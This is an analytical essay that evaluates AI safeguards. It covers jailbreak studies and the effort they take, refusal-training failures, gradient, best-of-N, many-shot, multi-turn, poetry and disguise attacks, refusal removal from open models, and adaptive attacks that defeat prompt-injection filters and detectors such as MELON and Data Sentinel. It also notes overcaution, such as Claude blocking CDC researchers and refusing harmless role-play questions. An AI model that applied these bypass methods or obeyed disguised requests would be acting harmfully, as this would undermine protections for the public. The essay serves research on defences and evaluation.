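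By 2026 hacking was also among the better-protected subjects, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured.

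The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of tests before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own tests and outside testers' work.

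These times are shorter than those from Anthropic's contests, where the four universal jailbreaks of the original filters took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates, and the one that beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The systems and questions were different, however, and the institute's staff test safeguards professionally. By the institute's figures, a bypass takes experts roughly one working day for the best-defended subjects, so the claim that it takes them days overstates the time.

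### Which harms the guardrails cover

Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate effort by the companies, and thinks the models' growing intelligence has contributed little. AISI checked this with data from a public contest run with the company Gray Swan AI, comparing each model's score on a science test with how often attacks on it succeeded. Differences in test scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies sees a slight trend in favour of the more capable models, but it is far smaller than a 40-fold change.

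This finding is encouraging for developers because it implies that work on guardrails is effective. It also means that buyers can't assume a newer, more capable model is safer. Developers have to choose which subjects to protect, and they have apparently chosen to do little for most of them. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in a category the developer was defending.

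Biological weapons were a natural place to start because the harm could be enormous and a company can refuse detailed questions about making them without inconveniencing many customers. A seven-hour obstacle is also likely to stop the people the company most needs to stop, those without the skill to do the work alone. The cost argument is weaker for hacking because many of the serious attackers are already professionals, and a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service can easily spare an expert for a day.

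Open-weight models limit the argument further. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply train away its refusals and run it without filters, and the developer can't fix copies that other people hold. AISI cites estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If those estimates are right, even a perfect guardrail on a closed model would delay many attackers who are willing to wait by less than a year.

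AISI accepts this and argues that the delay is valuable in itself. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users, during which governments and companies can prepare. The buffer's value depends on what they do with it. In cybersecurity they can do a lot, because a software maker that finds a flaw before attackers do can repair it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warns that this advantage may shrink.

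### What an hour of expert time measures

The hours the institute spent probably understate the effort an outsider would need. When it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and access to the monitoring models' reasoning. The company also switched off some protections and enforcement so that the testers could attack the rest separately. An ordinary attacker has none of these advantages and may lose an account while searching for an attack that works, as some real attackers already have because of monitoring.

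Automation, however, reduces the expert hours an attack takes, because software does the searching. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a chatbot refused to give the institute's red team instructions for making anthrax, but complied after a program had sent it thousands of prompts. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For attackers with such a tool, the main costs are computing time and accounts to send the prompts from. Thousands of failed prompts are much easier to notice than a handful, so automation makes detection more important and trained refusals less important.

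Developers can automate the search for jailbreaks too, and they have more money than most attackers. But they have to find nearly all the usable jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one high-end chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and the institute's testers still found some.

The hours are even harder to interpret because attackers can share their methods. The institute's ten-minute result on the earlier model used an attack already published by someone else, while its expert had to invent one for the later model. Part of the 40-fold difference is therefore the time it took to invent an attack. If the seven-hour method became public, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes.

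Whether a shared jailbreak keeps saving attackers effort depends on how fast the developer finds out and responds. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people have come across on social media and forums. OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds protections and tests again. A method that took seven hours to invent saves other attackers little effort if it stops working the next day, but if it works for six months, the effort per attacker falls close to zero. How long a known jailbreak keeps working would be at least as informative as how long it took to find.

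### The price in false alarms

A stricter filter usually makes attacks harder, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Because harmless requests are far more common than malicious ones, they make up most of what the filter blocks. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 100 flagged requests would be malicious.

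In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Raising *t* from 99% to 100% would hardly change the answer, but cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would make about 1 alarm in 11 correct.

The final version of Anthropic's filters refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 1 request in 10,000 were malicious, at most 100 of those 500 refusals could be correct. The share of people asking for help with chemical or biological weapons is probably much lower, in which case nearly all the refusals are mistakes.

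The two-stage design is a sensible response to this problem. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final version flags about 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged requests end in a refusal. The developer can make the probe very sensitive because its false alarms use only a little extra computing, whereas a false alarm from the second stage denies a user an answer.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A student who has to rephrase a question loses a minute. If the company in the first example banned every user who set off an alarm, it would ban about 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

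A developer can identify malicious users much more accurately by waiting for several flagged requests than by acting on one. Suppose that a filter classifies 99% of requests correctly, that 100 of a million users are malicious, and that every user sends three requests. If the filter's mistakes are independent, it flags all three requests from about 97 of the malicious users and only about one innocent user. This is partly why account monitoring appeals so much to developers.

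In practice, though, a filter's mistakes aren't independent. A chemistry teacher who sets off the filter on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday, and Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. A pattern of alarms therefore singles out honest specialists as well as attackers. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is a "coarse tool" in cybersecurity and may flag some valuable defensive work.

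Guardrails hinder specialists most where attackers and defenders send the same requests, as with Vassilev's question about breaking banks' encryption. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models, but admits they can get in the way of harmless users. It lets those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Some of the additional blocks must have stopped attackers, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many because it counts activity that is only "potentially" harmful. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Fable 5.

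## Whether trained refusals hold

Refusal training stops nearly everyone who asks plainly. When Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 leading models for their *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, fewer than 4% of undisguised harmful requests got a harmful answer. But refusal training did little to stop the participants in Anthropic's contest, who had learned to make their questions sound innocent.

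### Two causes of failure

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation for why trained refusals fail, and proposes two causes. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. For example, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model tends to comply because that instruction is harmless. A refusal rarely comes straight after a cheerful agreement in its training text, so the model is then likely to answer the request.

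The second cause, "mismatched generalization", is that refusal training misses many kinds of input that the model can process. A model learns language from an enormous variety of text, but developers use a much smaller set of examples to train it to refuse. GPT-4 could decode Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits, and it answered about a third of the harmful requests encoded that way, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English.

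Wei and colleagues tested their idea on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 with 32 requests, taken mostly from the developers' safety tests. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate. Their best single attack, which combined several tricks, worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. An attacker who could choose among 28 attacks could get an answer to every request from each model. On another 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the top three attacks worked for 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude.

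They also tested whether the attacks worked for the reasons they proposed. When they replaced the cheerful agreement with "Hello!", the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, as expected if the agreement helped the attack succeed. But the test used only 32 requests, so the difference was five answers. The Base64 result is more striking because GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to encoded requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand.

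These experiments are consistent with the two causes but can't prove them, since outsiders didn't know exactly how the companies had trained their models. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the explanation as a hypothesis and the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

If this explanation is right, the two causes need different remedies. A developer can narrow the gap in coverage by training on more kinds of input, though each new ability may widen it again. The conflict between helping and refusing will remain as long as one model has to do both. Wei and colleagues suspected that removing this conflict would mean teaching human values from the start of training instead of adding refusals at the end.

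Claude v1.3 shows the limits of repairing one weakness at a time. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-playing attack in the study failed. But Claude also refused a harmless question asked within the same role play, and other attacks still worked.

A developer may not want to close a loophole that also has legitimate uses. According to The Indian Express, researchers at the security company LayerX found in April 2026 that Claude would attack a computer network if they said they were testing its defences. They told Anthropic, which had not closed the loophole weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks.

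### Letting software find the words

People found the early jailbreaks by manual trial and error. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, showed that software could find them. The program adds a string of tokens, which usually looks like gibberish, to the end of a forbidden request. It uses the model's parameters to estimate which changes to the string would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. By running this search over many requests and several models at once, the researchers obtained strings that also worked on requests and models they hadn't used in the search.

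The program needs access to a model's parameters, so the researchers ran it on small open-weight models and then tried the resulting strings on commercial ones. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. One possible reason is that Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's output and so resembled OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave some companies little protection, but an attacker couldn't count on a string working on every model.

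Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their attack before publishing it. Other researchers tried to train models to resist it. One of these models, the open-weight R2D2, was trained on strings like those the attack uses.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first circulated in 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) defeated R2D2 and every other model they tried. Their attacks succeeded on all 50 test requests, on models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only a score of ten out of ten counted as a success. The researchers also checked the answers themselves and found that GPT-4's scores were too high about a fifth of the time for Claude 2.1, but rarely for the other models.

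"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" describes attacks adapted to each model. Against Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model, the standard prompt failed on every request, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model's refusals held. Half the requests succeeded when a program made random changes to a string at the end of the prompt and kept those that made the model more likely to agree. When the program started from a string that had already worked on an easier request, every request succeeded.

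Some of the attacks relied on features of the interfaces through which companies sold access to their models. OpenAI's interface reported how likely the model was to choose particular words, and the attacker's program used this to measure its progress. Anthropic's let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply, so an attacker could start it with an agreement to comply. A company can withdraw such features without retraining the model. OpenAI changed a setting that two other search attacks needed, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that this made those attacks useless. Developers have otherwise published little about what they fixed after each attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from better refusals.

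### Asking again

Two attacks that Anthropic described in 2024 rely on persistence. In one, many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then asks a real one. The model tends to continue the pattern, and adding examples makes the attack more effective.

The other, cruder attack sends the same request repeatedly with random changes, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers from Anthropic and several other institutions, tested it on 159 requests, stopping on each one when the model gave a harmful answer or had received 10,000 versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain English, 41% within 100 altered versions and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered about 50% within 100 versions per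 request, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000.

The researchers read every answer that their software had flagged as harmful. They counted any answer that contained relevant information, even an incomplete one, although they say most were comprehensive.

A successful prompt produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. Scrambling the letters raised the odds of a harmful answer but did not guarantee one. A model picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, and a single refusal is weak evidence that it will keep refusing.

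Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate after *N* attempts:

−log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. If Claude's two results above lie on such a curve, *b* is about 0.28 and a million attempts would get answers to about 93% of the requests. The researchers used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the text results at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow this law cleanly, so the million-attempt figure is little more than a guess.

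Repetition makes the scoring rule more important, because a grader that makes occasional mistakes gets thousands of chances to make one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for the usual refusal phrases, but 50% when another language model judged the content. The researchers put it at 42% after their own informal reading.

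The two Anthropic methods also work well together. Adding many-shot examples cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. Mrinank Sharma, who helped supervise the study of repeated attempts, later led the work on Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters rather than better refusal training.

### Asking gradually

Most of these attacks use a single message, but people usually talk to a chatbot for several turns. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) tested whether defences that resisted automated attacks would also resist a conversation. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies red teams to AI developers. They included Riley Goodside, whose examples had made prompt injection famous two years earlier.

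Experienced red teamers attacked four research defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. For each of 240 forbidden answers, up to three red teamers in turn had 30 minutes each to obtain it through an ordinary chat window. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker, a second person and a classifier all agreed. The red teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose makers had reported single-digit attack success rates. One of the four, Cygnet, came from Gray Swan AI, the company that Fredrikson runs. Its developers had reported that no automated attack got through, but the red teamers succeeded 70.4% of the time.

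Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn. The study can't show how much of the difference was due to the extra turns, because the human attackers were also more inventive than the software. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing human and automated attacks. The defended models also lacked the filters that a commercial service might add.

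*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the weakness to the second of Wei's causes, since developers had included few long conversations in their safety training. Developers should be able to fix that omission, and OpenAI, at least, now tests for the weakness.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2026 Cisco, which sells security products, tested current commercial models in conversation, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Amazon's Nova and xAI's Grok. Cisco's researchers adopted personas, rephrased requests after a refusal and approached forbidden subjects gradually. No model resisted completely, and Grok became much more vulnerable when the testers switched on its reasoning mode. But the magazine doesn't give the total number of models, the success rates or the scoring rule, and even a model that failed once in a thousand conversations would count as not resisting completely.

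Cisco's biological test of July 2026 is more alarming. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers drew information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. They succeeded up to 88% of the time, and none of the models was fully resistant. The 88% is a maximum, so it may not hold for all three. Constantin also doesn't explain what counted as success, and "information about biological weapons" could mean a paragraph from a textbook or a laboratory procedure that works.

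The result can be reconciled with the AI Security Institute's finding that an expert needed more than seven hours to get past one model's biological safeguards, because the institute was looking for a universal jailbreak. A method that works across the whole subject is much harder to find than a few prohibited facts. Cisco has a commercial reason to emphasise failures, but the institute's testers have also always got through eventually.

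Constantin adds that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If both accounts are right, the safeguards stopped some people who had a very good reason to ask, while Cisco's testers got past them through conversation.

### Poetry and theology

A disguised request can work in a single message. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending with a request for something forbidden. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models, and 62% of the replies were unsafe.

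The New York Times article that The Indian Express republished says poetry tricked 31 systems. It seems to have combined this study with the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, which came from the same laboratory five months later. The benchmark tested 31 models, but none of its five disguises was poetry.

In both studies, three open-weight language models graded each reply as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people settled the doubtful cases. For the poetry study, people also checked a sample of the grades. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave harmful instructions or just engaged willingly with the request, so some of the replies behind the 62% may have been of no use to a criminal.

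The 20 poems are also a small sample that the researchers chose themselves. Their larger test is better evidence: they had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, then compared results for the verse and prose versions.

| Developer | Unsafe replies to prose | Unsafe replies to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
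| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

"Universal" is too strong a word for these results. Verse hardly worked on Anthropic's models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose. Results differ so much between developers that training, or some other protection built into the service, must be able to stop most of these attacks.

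Smaller models often resisted the poems better than larger ones from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano answered none of the 20 handwritten poems, and the full GPT-5 answered two. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out the request in a poem. In that case, they are safe for the same reason GPT-3.5 Turbo was immune to Base64, and a more capable successor could lose that protection.

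The later study suggests that resistance to one disguise doesn't carry over to others. Galisai and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as theological disputes, bureaucratic documents, cyberpunk tales, fragmented texts and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. They then asked the target model for an interpretation that would reveal the forbidden instructions. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.84% to about 55%, ranging from 37% for the memoirs to 65% for the theological disputes.

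Anthropic again had the lowest rate, but it was now 16.7%, and OpenAI's was about 42%. The two studies used different sets of models, so these figures don't show that either company's refusals got worse. The most likely explanation is that a model can learn to recognise a dangerous request written as a poem without learning to recognise the same request written as a theological argument, as Wei's second cause would predict.

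The 55% average covers requests that vary widely in seriousness. The disguises worked most often on requests for advice about elections, at 69%, but they also worked on 57% of the requests that the researchers classed under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The researchers sent each prompt only once and did not adapt it to the model, whereas a persistent attacker could try repeatedly and tailor the prompts.

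According to MLex, the laboratory is a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. DEXAI therefore benefits if developers and regulators think the standard tests are too easy. Google responded publicly in general terms. La Gaceta's *La poesía puede hackear la IA* reports that Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, said the company was updating its safeguards to detect harmful intent behind an artistic surface.

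### Removing the refusals

Anyone who can change a model's parameters can remove its refusals altogether, whereas an attacker who disguises requests has to get past the refusals each time.

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models. The customer supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Models learn to refuse through training, so more training can undo their refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, through OpenAI's own service, was enough to do so.

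Later models had the same problem. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that fine-tuning attacks studied at Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab bypassed the guardrails of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. The article does not explain what counted as a bypass, so the figures are best read as a sign that the attack still worked. The company at least still controls the service, so it can inspect the fine-tuning examples, test the resulting model, run filters around it or close the customer's account.

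None of that is possible once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. The New York Times article describes Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with very little effort. Such tools compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusal, and edit the model's parameters to suppress it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that removing refusals had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. He sells protection against such misuse, but the tool is public, so anyone can check whether it works.

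Refusal training cannot constrain someone who has the model's parameters. A refusal is the output of the model's calculations, and that person can change any number in them. They can also leave the parameters unchanged and write the first words of the reply themselves, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did through Anthropic's interface. If an attempt fails, they can restore the original file and try again as often as they like, with nobody monitoring them.

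Refusal training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself, which they call unlearning. Li and colleagues tested one such method on 43 questions about biology that could be misused. Their red teamers, who had no technical training in biosecurity, spent 240 hours trying to recover the answers. They succeeded on a considerably larger share of the questions than six automated attacks combined, and they did it through conversation, without changing the model's parameters. The knowledge was evidently still in the model, but it was harder to extract, since the red teamers' success rate was lower than against any of the four refusal defences.

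Tamper-resistant training is a more direct defence. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore the forbidden behaviour, and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published such a method in 2024 and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack could defeat such protections. R2D2 had failed in much the same way, because training it against one attack had not protected it against another.

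Even a method that survived every known attack could only make attacks more expensive. Someone with enough data and computing power can teach a model the missing knowledge again, just as they could teach a model that never had it. Tamper-resistance could still be useful if only a well-funded group could afford the retraining.

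## Whether filters and protective prompts hold

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without any filter or system prompt. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce both, in the hope that they stop the requests the model fails to refuse. It also needs them to defend against prompt injections, which refusal training does little to stop.

### What each protection has to get right

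The easiest protection to add is a warning in the system prompt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that developers early on added short lines such as "browsing: disable", and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable".

Later versions are more elaborate. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the real task comes last. Spotlighting adds markers to show the model which text to trust, much like those around the CV in David C's example. RPO uses a program to search for a warning that makes a model refuse a collection of known attacks.

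All of these work only if the model gives the developer's words more weight than the attacker's, whatever the attacker writes. Sandwiching also assumes the attacker wants to distract the model from the user's task. Reminding the model of the task doesn't help if the attacker instead presents the malicious action as a step the model has to complete before it can do the task.

A filter doesn't rely on the main model to resist attacks, but it has to recognise attacks worded in ways its developers never saw while letting ordinary text through. It also has to interpret text as the main model does, because an attacker can use anything that the model can interpret and the filter can't.

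Some filters look for only certain kinds of attack. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's PromptGuard 2 looks for explicit tricks, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions or imitating the model's internal formatting. These tricks are repetitive, so a classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor can learn to spot them. A hidden instruction worded like a routine office procedure contains none of these tricks, so the filter may miss it.

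### The standard of adaptive testing

Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows how their system works, a principle from an 1883 essay by Auguste Kerckhoffs. Researchers trying to protect image classifiers from doctored pictures had to relearn it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 recently published defences, although the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence.

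Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini later examined defences for language models with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere (Nasr and colleagues, USENIX Security conference, 2026). They found that these defences were tested less well than defences for image classifiers had been a decade earlier. Most developers replayed old attacks from a fixed list or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

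Nasr and colleagues didn't invent a new attack. They describe the existing ones as a loop:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Use these to improve the next proposals, and repeat.

They ran this loop in four ways. One is gradient search, which uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes of wording would help, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable and used it on only one defence. Another is reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model makes five attempts at a goal and receives the system's reply and a score after each one. After 32 sessions, the training program adjusts the attacking model to make the highest-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

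Evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrites the better ones, and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search can query the defended system at most 800 times. The last method was a contest for people.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences. Three were the protective prompts described above, and three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) trained the model on examples of attacks. Four were filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on a test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

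Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. It reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, because an attacking program can learn to get failed attacks scored as successes.

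They also compared the evolutionary search with the standard fixed attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, on seven of the defences. They ran both attacks themselves, on about 80 cases.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
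| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The table has no column for the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini because every entry would be zero, even the one for no defence. A company could therefore have tested a useless filter on GPT-5 Mini with that attack and truthfully reported that nothing got through.

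The results also depend more on the model than the headline figure suggests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective prompts make a system no more robust than an undefended one. That fits the results for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to put down to chance in 80 cases. The researchers expect that a larger budget would have raised the figures for GPT-5 Mini, which may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it.

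PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many harmless tasks. PromptGuard hardly interfered with harmless tasks, but it also stopped almost no attacks.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the documents. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from a document, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction to take the malicious action only when the agent isn't summarising. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with it.

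Data Sentinel gives a separate model the suspicious text along with a secret word to repeat. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably hijacked it. The attacking model got past Data Sentinel every time. It learned to write text that still let the separate model repeat the word but changed the user's task, for instance from judging the mood of a message to judging whether it was spam.

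Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks were bound to fail against them. Five of the fourteen authors had helped to develop CaMeL, and another, Sander Schulhoff, calls the guardrail industry a waste of money, so several of them had reason to welcome these results. But several also work for Google, which sells a filter of its own, Model Armor. Separate tests in *AutoDojo* had similar results, with adaptive attacks defeating most of the defences that had stopped the standard ones.

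### The human contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the online contest. Each challenge paired a user's request with an attacker's goal, and participants wrote hidden text for the agent to come across. They could watch its reasoning and actions. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't say whether a defence was in place. They paid $200 for the shortest successful text on each challenge, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

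Participants defeated every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on sandwiching and 69 on MELON. As a group, they succeeded on all 29 combinations of defence and model that allowed a comparison with the evolutionary search, which succeeded on 69%. But the group included hundreds of people, while the search was a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations, and the search did better than two of them.

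In the "every challenge" result, a defence also counts as beaten if one person gets through once. The share of submissions that succeeded was far lower, and MELON looks much better by that measure. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That difference matters a great deal if an attacker gets only one try.

Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of the six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. It's hard to see how a filter could help an attacker, but the same task appeared with and without the filter, so some participants may have reused texts that had already worked. Such comparisons are too loose to rank the defences, which also makes similar claims about MELON's 0.4% risky.

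### How closely the attacker resembles a real one

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say they aren't measuring how hard each defence is to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors isn't secure in the way a good cipher is. That is true, but people who defend guardrails as obstacles never claimed that level of security, and are asking instead how much effort and money a bypass takes.

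The paper contains a partial answer. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, it needed 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON. These medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the effort. Even so, a hundred queries to a language model cost a criminal very little, though they may be enough to attract attention.

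The attacker's access is less realistic than the budget. The search received each filter's verdict and confidence score. Anyone can get the same information by downloading Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard or PIGuard, but a commercial filter may reveal less. More importantly, a criminal who plants text in an email usually can't watch the victim's assistant respond to it. He can buy a mass-market assistant and practise on his own account, but this works much less well for an agent that a bank has built for itself.

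The search was also run with the user's request already known. Several of the published attacks refer to the list of participants that the user had requested, and would make little sense if the assistant were doing a different task. A real attacker often has to guess the request. For these reasons, the figures above 90% are probably higher than a stranger with one email could achieve. In a jailbreak, the attacker sees every reply, so giving the search that feedback is realistic, although the company may close the account.

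*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, measured how much feedback helps attackers. Language models attacked other models in 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, compared with between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could read each reply and change its approach over 15 rounds.

Those rates are much lower than the ones in Nasr's table, and the models were newer, but the tasks differed and attackers had only 15 rounds. The benchmark tested the models' own resistance, without separate filters. Each attempt also started a new conversation, so the defending model couldn't detect repeated attempts, as account monitoring might.

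A low average can hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 8.3%, against 11.1% for GPT-5.4, though Jain and colleagues treat the two rates as equivalent. Yet in one scenario 60% of attacks on Opus succeeded, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Judging by the number of published transcripts, each model faced 15 attacks per scenario, so these percentages represent nine successes and one. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct attacks as the best of them alone, which suggests that a test with a single attacker will miss many attacks.

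### Prompts the filter has not seen

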